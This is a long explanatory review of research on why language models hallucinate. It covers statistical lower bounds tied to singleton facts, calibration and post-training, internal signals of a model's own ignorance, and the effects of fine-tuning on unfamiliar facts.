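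Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a model that predicts its training text well, generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is the *Nature* version of one OpenAI released in September 2025.

### The bound and its proof

The theorem starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and erroneous texts, E. The number of texts in each is |V| and |E|. The training text is "error-free" in the sense that its probability distribution, p, gives no probability to anything in E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that the model's own distribution, p̂, gives to E, which is the share of everything the model writes that is erroneous.

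Next comes a test of judgement. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors drawn from E with equal probability. The model's verdict on a text comes from the probability it gives that text: more than 1/|E| counts as "valid", and anything else as "error". The share of test items it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

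The term |V| / |E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates the texts it classifies as valid and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. If those texts make up 80% of both the model's output and the training distribution, δ is 0. This differs from the calibration error worked out earlier, which compared confidence with accuracy.

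The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the model judges an erroneous text valid. That text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so the text adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
2. Suppose the model judges some valid texts erroneous, and these make up a share b of the training distribution. Since valid texts are half of the test, this adds b/2 to err_iiv.
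3. Unless δ is large, the model must also generate texts that it judges erroneous with a total probability of about b. Few of these can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. At least b − |V|/|E| − δ therefore goes to real errors.
4. Adding the two kinds of misjudgement together gives the bound.

A small invented example illustrates the theorem. Suppose the text states the birthdays of 100 people, each equally often. Ignoring leap years, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 possible false ones. The training sample mentions only 80 of the people. A model that has learned as well as possible gives each of those 80 true statements a probability of 1/100. If it also has the other 20 names, it spreads the remaining 20% evenly over their 7,300 possible birthdays, since nothing favours one date over another.

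Each of these guesses has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model classifies them all as errors. It misclassifies 20 true statements, or 10% of the test, and classifies the rest correctly. With δ at 0, the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 100/36,400, or 19.7%. Although the training text contained no mistakes, the model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because 364 of every 365 guesses are wrong.

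The same model could avoid all errors by writing only about the 80 people it has read about, or by writing "I don't know" in place of every guess. In both cases δ rises to 0.20 and the bound no longer rules out any error rate. But pre-training rewards predicting the text, and the model would then do that less well, because the text gives a birthday for one of the other 20 people a fifth of the time and never contains "I don't know".

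### Facts that appear once

A developer can't list the facts missing from a training set, but can estimate how often they will come up. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. This is because, when each sighting is compared with the other 99, only those 20 are of a new species. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* cites a guarantee under which an estimate from a million independent observations is within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth 99% of the time.

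*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) analyzes a model that writes without a prompt, trained on documents that each contain at most one claim, always a true one. It proves that the model's hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once, minus miscalibration and some usually small terms. For example, if half of the posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why contain facts found nowhere else in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

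The 2026 theorem on arbitrary facts adds prompts and abstentions:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers any prompt has (364 for birthdays). The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full formula gives a lower minimum. With perfect calibration, it is about 19% for a billion training examples and less than 8% for a million, because the term in N is still large. The paper also describes a calibrated learning procedure whose error rate is at most about sr, so no theorem could guarantee a much higher rate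 under the same assumptions.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a thousand mentions cover five celebrities 160 times each and 200 other people once each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 200 of the 205 people are singletons. The theorem predicts errors about people whose birthdays never appeared in the data, and it uses the singleton rate to estimate how often such people come up. It doesn't predict errors about the singletons themselves, whose birthdays a model could have memorized.

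The result depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors, and each fact has only one possible wording.
- The questions come up in the same proportions in use as in training.
- Every answer is random and independent of the others, so a twin's birthday, for example, would be no help.

The proof relies most on the last assumption. Nothing a model learned can depend on a birthday it never saw, so the proof can treat that birthday as drawn at random after training. Kalai and colleagues expect unrealistic proportions and multiple wordings to make real error rates higher, but a model with partial clues could have an error rate below the bound.

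Nobody knows the singleton rate of a web-scale training set, meaning the fraction of its facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many naturally occurring collections, this fraction stays constant however large the collection grows. If facts on the web behave this way, more text of the same kind will keep adding facts that appear only once. That would limit how much a larger or more accurate training set can help with birthdays, but not with national capitals, which appear so often that models rarely get them wrong.

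Missing facts do not explain every hallucination. Models have often invented books and articles, even though publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing titles. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,925 questions that required choosing between two similar scientists. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Einstein and Fermi. When the two names were the only options, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

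### Whether abstention or more data escapes the bound

The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid response, but Kalai and colleagues concluded that removing errors from the training text and adding plenty of abstentions would not solve the problem. Their calibrated procedure reproduces the text's rate of abstention. If pages about obscure people say "date of birth unknown" 30% of the time, a model asked about someone it has never read about declines 30% of the time and makes up a date the other 70%. The abstentions reflect what the writers did not know, so they are of little use to a model with different gaps in its knowledge. Phi-4's refusals worked better because Microsoft had matched them to the model's own failures.

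The theorem rules out a model that fits error-free text well, has many arbitrary facts left to learn and still rarely errs. It does not make hallucination inevitable, and OpenAI explicitly rejects that reading because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and Vempala likewise expected training after pre-training to reduce hallucination but make the model less well calibrated.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They assumed that true statements are rare and that nothing marks one unseen statement as more likely to be true than another. Under these assumptions, almost all of that probability is expected to fall on false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated, and a model can avoid hallucinating altogether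 only by producing nothing but statements it has already seen. The assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can produce true statements that nobody has written down.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses a different argument, though its title seems to promise a rebuttal. Earlier researchers had used the theory of computation to prove that every language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues reply that an infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny probability of coming up. They prove that, with a suitable training method and enough good data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes.

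This is compatible with the bound for arbitrary facts, because few unseen facts remain if a model has read the answer to almost every question that anyone will ask. Kalai and Vempala draw the training data and the real world from the same distribution, and the two differ only because the training sample is finite. Suzuki and colleagues put this result outside their scope on the grounds that the two follow different distributions, which is not quite right. The practical disagreement is about how much data would be enough. For one-off facts such as the birthdays of private individuals, the data may not exist in any public text.

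### Why predicting text produces calibration

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pre-training tends to make it small. If a model assigns 70% probability to a kind of continuation that occurs 60% of the time, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. Training adjusts the weights to reduce loss, so it should make a correction this simple.

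Kalai and colleagues make the same argument for δ. They multiply the probability of every text in T, the set that the model classifies as valid, by a factor s, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, changing s slightly in the right direction would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change should end training with a small δ. A small δ is a weak condition, because a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of 0 without having learned any language.

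The argument applies to any training text, good or bad. If 30% of the pages that answer a question repeat a myth, the best predictor of those pages gives the myth a probability of 30%. Removing the pages that repeat the myth does not change the training objective, so the model becomes calibrated to the cleaned text instead. If every question in that text comes with a confident answer, a model that predicts the text well will answer every question confidently.

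### Calibration of meaning, and how later training breaks it

A model can match the probabilities of tokens without having the right confidence in an answer, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration extends to meaning. They had models attempt each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and, like Wei and colleagues, measured confidence by how often the most common answer came up. They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, including SimpleQA.

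Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a full sentence. Calibration did not improve with accuracy, so a small model that knows little can still have confidence that matches how often it is right. This does not stop it from hallucinating, because, as with o1-preview, a user who asks only once does not see that its answers disagree.

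Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation for when calibration of meaning appears. To correct overconfidence in an answer, a model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so it must in effect already represent how likely it is to end up giving that answer. A model can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation. As they predicted, base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. The models were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the alternatives.

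Training after pre-training often harmed calibration too, usually by making models overconfident. The effect seems to depend on the kind of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning still rewards accurate prediction of text and preference training does not. However, the comparison covers only one family of models.

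OpenAI had reported a similar loss of calibration for GPT-4 in 2023. In its plots, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, because post-training also reduced hallucination, but they note that a multiple-choice test measures a different kind of calibration from theirs. A model can lose calibration by declining to answer more often than the training text does, but it can also do so by growing overconfident in wrong answers, which makes it no more honest.

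### Repeating examples on purpose

If lower hallucination requires some miscalibration, a developer might introduce it deliberately. Miao and Kearns (2025) tried this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, after checking the link between hallucination and facts seen once, which they call monofacts. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, listing two actors, the title, the director, the genre and the year. As they raised the share of monofacts from 0% to 100% by varying how often each statement was repeated, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose. Because the theory's lower bound on hallucination subtracts miscalibration, a hallucination rate below the share of monofacts is consistent with the theory.

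In one experiment, researchers gave extra weight to a few statements in the training data without changing the share of monofacts, which are facts that appear only once. In some cases, counting each of 312 statements one extra time, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination. Giving extra weight to every statement had no effect because the changes cancelled out.

For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small, older language models on 10,000 synthetic biographies. In one experiment with T5-small, about 28% of the facts were monofacts. Two thirds of the way through training, Miao and Kearns began repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, and miscalibration rose. The model's errors in completing particular facts, such as a named person's birthday, stayed at about the same level after the repetition began, whereas they would have kept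 falling slowly with ordinary training.

The effect of repetition depended on when in training it happened, and nobody has explained well why. Late repetition helped both T5 models but made hallucination worse in the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repetition at the start of training helped the GPT-2 models, but by only 8–10%. Repetition at both the start and the end helped none of the four models.

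Miao and Kearns conclude that their results challenge the practice of deduplicating all training data. Deduplication, a standard part of curation, removes repeated documents, so a fact that appeared on ten copies of a page may then appear only once. In the example with five celebrities and 200 other people, removing every repeated mention would raise the singleton rate from 20% to 100%. The bound would not then predict an error rate of 100%, because it assumes independent samples, and deduplicated samples are not independent. Real deduplication is less drastic, since it removes copies of a page but usually keeps separate pages that state the same fact in different words. Deduplication also helps prevent models from memorizing text at the expense of more general learning.

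It is also doubtful that repetition taught these models anything about their limits. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote freely, and a model that has seen some biographies many times can lower its error rate by writing about those people more often. It cannot do this when a user asks about a particular person unfamiliar to it. The test of completing particular facts is closer to that situation, and its results hardly changed. That test also did not record whether a model would have declined to answer if given the option.

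## Whether models carry a signal of their own ignorance

A model that never read someone's birthday can get the date right only by luck, but its internal computations might still differ from those it performs for a birthday it knows. The third premise of the case for "yes" was that a well-taught model clearly distinguishes, internally, between what it knows and what it does not. Experiments since 2022 have found a signal of this kind in many models, but the distinction is less clear than the premise suggests, and it is uncertain how much of the signal concerns the model's own knowledge.

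### Predicting one's own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model could predict, from a question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each of many TriviaQA questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then fine-tuned the model to predict these labels through an extra output, separate from the one that predicts tokens.

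The predictions of a 52-billion-parameter model were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but transferred unevenly to other tasks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Supplying a missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
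| School maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Values of 0.6 to 0.7 are better than chance but not very useful for deciding when to abstain. On the stories, the predictor trained only on trivia gave low scores to everything. Training on all four tasks fixed that, but the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on the maths problems, which neither training set included.

P(IK) did respond to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training examples contained no such articles.

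In 2023 Yin and colleagues introduced SelfAware, a test that mixes ordinary questions with ones nobody can answer, such as questions science has not settled. The test is convenient because the same questions are unanswerable for every model. But a model can do well by recognizing what unanswerable questions look like, without any information about the gaps in its own knowledge.

### Three ways of reading the signal

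Training a model to predict P(IK) changes the model. Most later researchers have instead tried to measure a model's confidence without changing it, using its token probabilities, the agreement among several of its answers, or its internal states.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it depends on the wording as well as the fact. P(True), the probability a model gives when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, avoids some of this problem. But Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt. It improved when they first showed the model several of its own answers to the question.

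Agreement among samples is a good guide to accuracy in base models, but measuring it takes many runs, and a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time. It also seems to work badly for questions that have no answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread. Across ten models, it separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average area under the ROC curve of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

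The remaining method uses the model's internal states. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on hidden states from questions or answers, labelled by whether the answer was correct. The probe usually multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. It can use information that never reaches the output, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders.

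Even a probe does not sharply separate what a model knows from what it doesn't. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 10,000 trivia questions. One version used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Questions far from the probe's dividing line separated cleanly into known and unknown, but near the line the two groups overlapped heavily. The paper attributes this to noisy labels, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a badly formatted right answer counts as ignorance. Some of the overlap is probably real, though, since a question that the model gets right in 15 of 30 attempts is neither clearly known nor clearly unknown.

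These methods can give very different results for the same question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Proposed answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
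| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", and P(True) rates "BMW Group" as highly as "Volvo Buses". Only the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. However, it scores every answer below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject the right answers too.

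### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use such information in *Do I Know This Entity?* by changing the hidden states and observing the effect on the answers.

They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary. For every feature they calculated a separation score:

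score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

Some features scored high for all four kinds of name, and others scored high in the opposite direction. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated a feature for known names, while "20 Angry Men" activated one for unknown names.

The chat version of that model declined some questions about unknown names and answered others. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to its hidden states, it declined almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known player. When they added the known-name feature to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the model made up an answer. The amounts they added were about twice the size of the hidden state, so these tests show what the features can do at unnatural strength.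 They also stopped the model from producing the unknown-name feature, which is a better test of its normal role, and this greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, before any training to refuse. Google included examples that encourage refusals when it fine-tuned the chat version, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. In the base model, the mechanism seems to help with recalling facts. Later parts of the network retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and the unknown-name feature reduces that attention.

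Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to respond that it lacks the information to answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" feature, which suppresses the circuit and lets the model answer. An unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, leaves the circuit on. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

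The circuit can also misfire without interference. If the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the "known entity" feature may still suppress the refusal, and the model makes up an answer. A signal about names is naturally prone to this error, because recognizing a name doesn't mean knowing the particular fact a user asks for. A model may know an actor's films but not the actor's birthday.

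Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that would predict whether a model's next answer would be wrong. The best one they found in a small chat model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary sentences about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

### Why models answer anyway

If models have a signal of their own ignorance, they should decline to answer more often than they do. Nguyen and colleagues studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions that had no definite answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed a document that was missing.

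They measured each model's leaning just before it wrote its first token:

margin = highest raw score of any token that begins an answer − highest raw score of any token that begins a refusal

A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average area under the curve of 0.81. It was generally lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

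To find where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every component of each model. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates first open and then closed. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed what they call the commit-abstain circuit, typically about 5% of the model. They divided the circuit into components that promote answering, mostly in earlier layers, and components that promote abstention, which act later. Even when a model declined to answer, its leaning towards answering grew through about the first 80% of the layers before reversing.

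Strengthening the abstention group by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the other group had the opposite effects. Both changes acted much like moving a cut-off, reducing one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

The labels for the two groups of components are imperfect, since removing those that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often. It also lowered the average area by 0.17. The models seem to rely heavily on these components to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the signal and the tendency to answer are not fully separate.

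A small network trained to read the circuit's components individually was better than the models themselves at deciding whether to answer or decline. It chose correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the margin, and reduced needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. On SelfAware, which it had not seen in training, its accuracy across twelve models was 73–80%, compared with 54–75% for the margin. The model therefore loses some of the information in the components when it adds them up. But a classifier that used whole hidden states did nearly as well, so the circuit is not the only place to find this information.

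Claude 3.5 Haiku starts with a refusal, which recognition cancels, whereas the ten open models start by leaning towards an answer, which a late correction may fail to cancel. In either case, the signal of ignorance can be present without stopping the model from answering. Both accounts may be right, since the two teams used different methods and kinds of questions, and the models had different training.

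### Facts that are stored but not recalled

The definition of "unknown" used so far, that a model fails to produce a fact, can include facts the model has stored. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. In the Volvo example, two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. The right answer scores higher in three pairs when answers are scored by the probability of generating them, in five by P(True), and in all eight by the probe.

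They did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best method based on token probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had to supply the answer in those cases, so this is a weaker kind of knowledge than being able to produce the answer.

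Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, extended the question to larger models whose internals they could not inspect. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it either continue the text or answer a question about the fact. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the text, two of them in reverse. A model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to name the band that played its first gig there. To count as able to recall a fact, a model had to answer all four questions correctly in more than half of its attempts.

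The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. It could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited.

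The first test may overstate how much a model has stored, because a hundred words of context can help it guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. The result is also compatible with the theorem about facts absent from a model's training data, because even the least visited Wikipedia pages are far more public than a private person's birthday.

These findings complicate the meaning of "I don't know". Someone who asks which band first played at the Boardwalk gains nothing from an answer that the model has stored but can't produce. If the model would otherwise name the wrong band, declining is better, and "I don't know" is a fair description of what it can do at that moment. But the model may be able to produce the answer if it reasons first. In the models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall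 directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that seemed not to be stored.

A model would therefore benefit from distinguishing facts it can't recall yet from facts it never learned. It could think longer about the first kind, and use a search engine or decline to answer for the second. The knowledge boundary also depends on how long the model thinks, so a question it should refuse when answering quickly may be one it could answer with more thought.

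Models do not reliably report what they know. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model said it did not know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

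### Concepts that do not exist

Researchers can avoid the difficulty of working out what a model has stored by asking it about things that nobody could know. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model gives about the remaining concepts is almost certainly made up.

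Jung and Gonen asked six open models about invented concepts. The models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, tested on a subset of the invented terms, showed a larger gap, at 6.3% for questions about existence and 41.6% for questions about meaning. The models often carried a signal that a concept was unfamiliar, but it affected their answers less when the question assumed the concept existed.

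The rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Model size did not reliably predict it. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the rate for questions about the meaning of invented names fell from 31.0% at 1.7 billion parameters to 9.9% at 14 billion, then rose to 23.5% at 32 billion.

Refusals were not always accurate either. Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them by hand and found false claims in 11. For instance, when asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that the crash was not widely known and then described a different accident that had not happened.

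Results on invented concepts would matter little if models treated real concepts differently, so Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with rare ones, which had at most 15 matches in the document collection, and common ones, which had at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare concepts, but only at 0.31 with the rate on common ones.

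A developer can use invented concepts to estimate how often a model will decline questions about rare ones. But the correlation is between averages, and does not show that a model declines questions about the particular rare concepts it has not learned. The similarity may even be a bad sign, because a rare disease has a real definition that the model may have learned, and a model that treats it like an invented disease will sometimes withhold an answer it could have given.

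### What the signal may be tracking

These measurements could all be accurate without showing self-knowledge. A feature for familiar names tracks familiarity, which need not match what the model knows. Unanswerable questions often have a recognizable form, so a model could detect them without assessing its own knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues state that their study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. P(IK) may largely measure how hard a question is for anyone. The rodeo example does not rule this out, because an article that contains the answer makes the question easier for every model.

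Kadavath and colleagues tested this last possibility with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different pre-training data. They compared the trivia questions that only A answered correctly with those that only B answered correctly. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, neither model should have given higher scores to the questions that only it answered correctly.

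| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Average P(IK) of B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Both models favoured their own questions, but only by about 6 percentage points. In a further experiment, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes. B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an area of 0.863 for both. A was worse than B at predicting B's successes, with 0.846 against 0.872. The signal therefore contains some information about the particular model, but much of it seems to be about the question.

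Declining questions based on a measure of difficulty can still prevent many errors, since models are most often wrong on obscure questions. But the model would also decline some obscure questions it could answer.

It would also miss facts the model has learned wrongly. Suppose a model's training data contains the same false date for a famous battle on many pages. The battle's name is familiar, the false date has a high probability, and repeated samples give the same date. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what people say. A probe might pick up other clues, but its power is limited. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing perfectly would have raised it to 44.3%.

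### Whether better text gives a clearer signal

The two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared also provide a small test of whether text quality affects how well a model predicts its own successes. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Model A's predictions were slightly worse, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.863, compared with 0.872 for Model B.

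This comparison used one pair of models from an experiment designed for another purpose. Repetition could have affected A as much as quality did, and the two areas come from different sets of right answers. The comparison shows no sign of a benefit from better text, but it can't rule one out.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models, including Microsoft's phi-4, which was pre-trained on carefully curated text. Phi-4's margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average area of 0.830, compared with 0.854 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.848 for Ministral 3 14B, two models of similar size. When the small network used the circuit instead, the areas were 0.888 for phi-4, 0.889 for Gemma and 0.877 for Ministral. Phi-4's signal was not unusually clear, although the models differ in many ways besides their pre-training text, and phi-4 had also had refusal training.

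Training on text chosen for a specialist field has had mixed effects on abstention. Jung and Gonen tested whether models with extra training in medicine or law would abstain from explaining invented terms from those fields. On medical terms, the medical model MedGemma failed to abstain 47.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma model of the same size. But BioMistral, another medical model, failed more often than the general Mistral model, at 76.0% against 66.8%. On legal terms, the legal model SaulLM failed 89.7% of the time, against 63.8% for Mistral.

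## What happens when fine-tuning teaches unfamiliar facts

Supervised fine-tuning uses far less text than pre-training, but it more directly affects how a model answers questions. The people who write the example answers rarely know which facts the model has already learned, so some of their answers will be correct but new to it. Researchers had suspected for some time that training on such answers makes a model hallucinate more. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), and several later studies have adopted their method.

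### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

The experiment used questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as "Where was X born?" and "What is the capital of X?" The model was the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out which facts it already knew, Gekhman and colleagues collected 170 answers to each question:

1. They prepared ten prompts, each with four solved questions of the same kind followed by the real one.
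2. With each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer, which is the one it gives when the program always picks the most probable next token.
3. With each prompt, they also sampled 16 answers with some randomness.

They then sorted the facts into four categories.

| Category | Top answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | – | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
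| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | – | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The categories are based on what the model can produce, so it may have stored some facts labelled Unknown. The label still proved fairly reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The automatic marking accepted only exact matches, but when the researchers checked 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong.

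### Slow learning and late damage

Gekhman and colleagues next built training sets of 6,142 questions and answers, with different shares of Unknown facts. They trained the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), and by the end it answered every training question correctly. They tested it on other facts of the same 12 kinds, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training.

The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy fell as it learned the rest. When half the examples were Unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% at the end of training.

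A simple formula fits the results from all the training sets fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Learning an Unknown example therefore hurt about as much as learning a known one helped. If Unknown facts make up half the training set, the formula predicts that learning all of them will cause a drop of 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points, which is close to the drop in the actual run.

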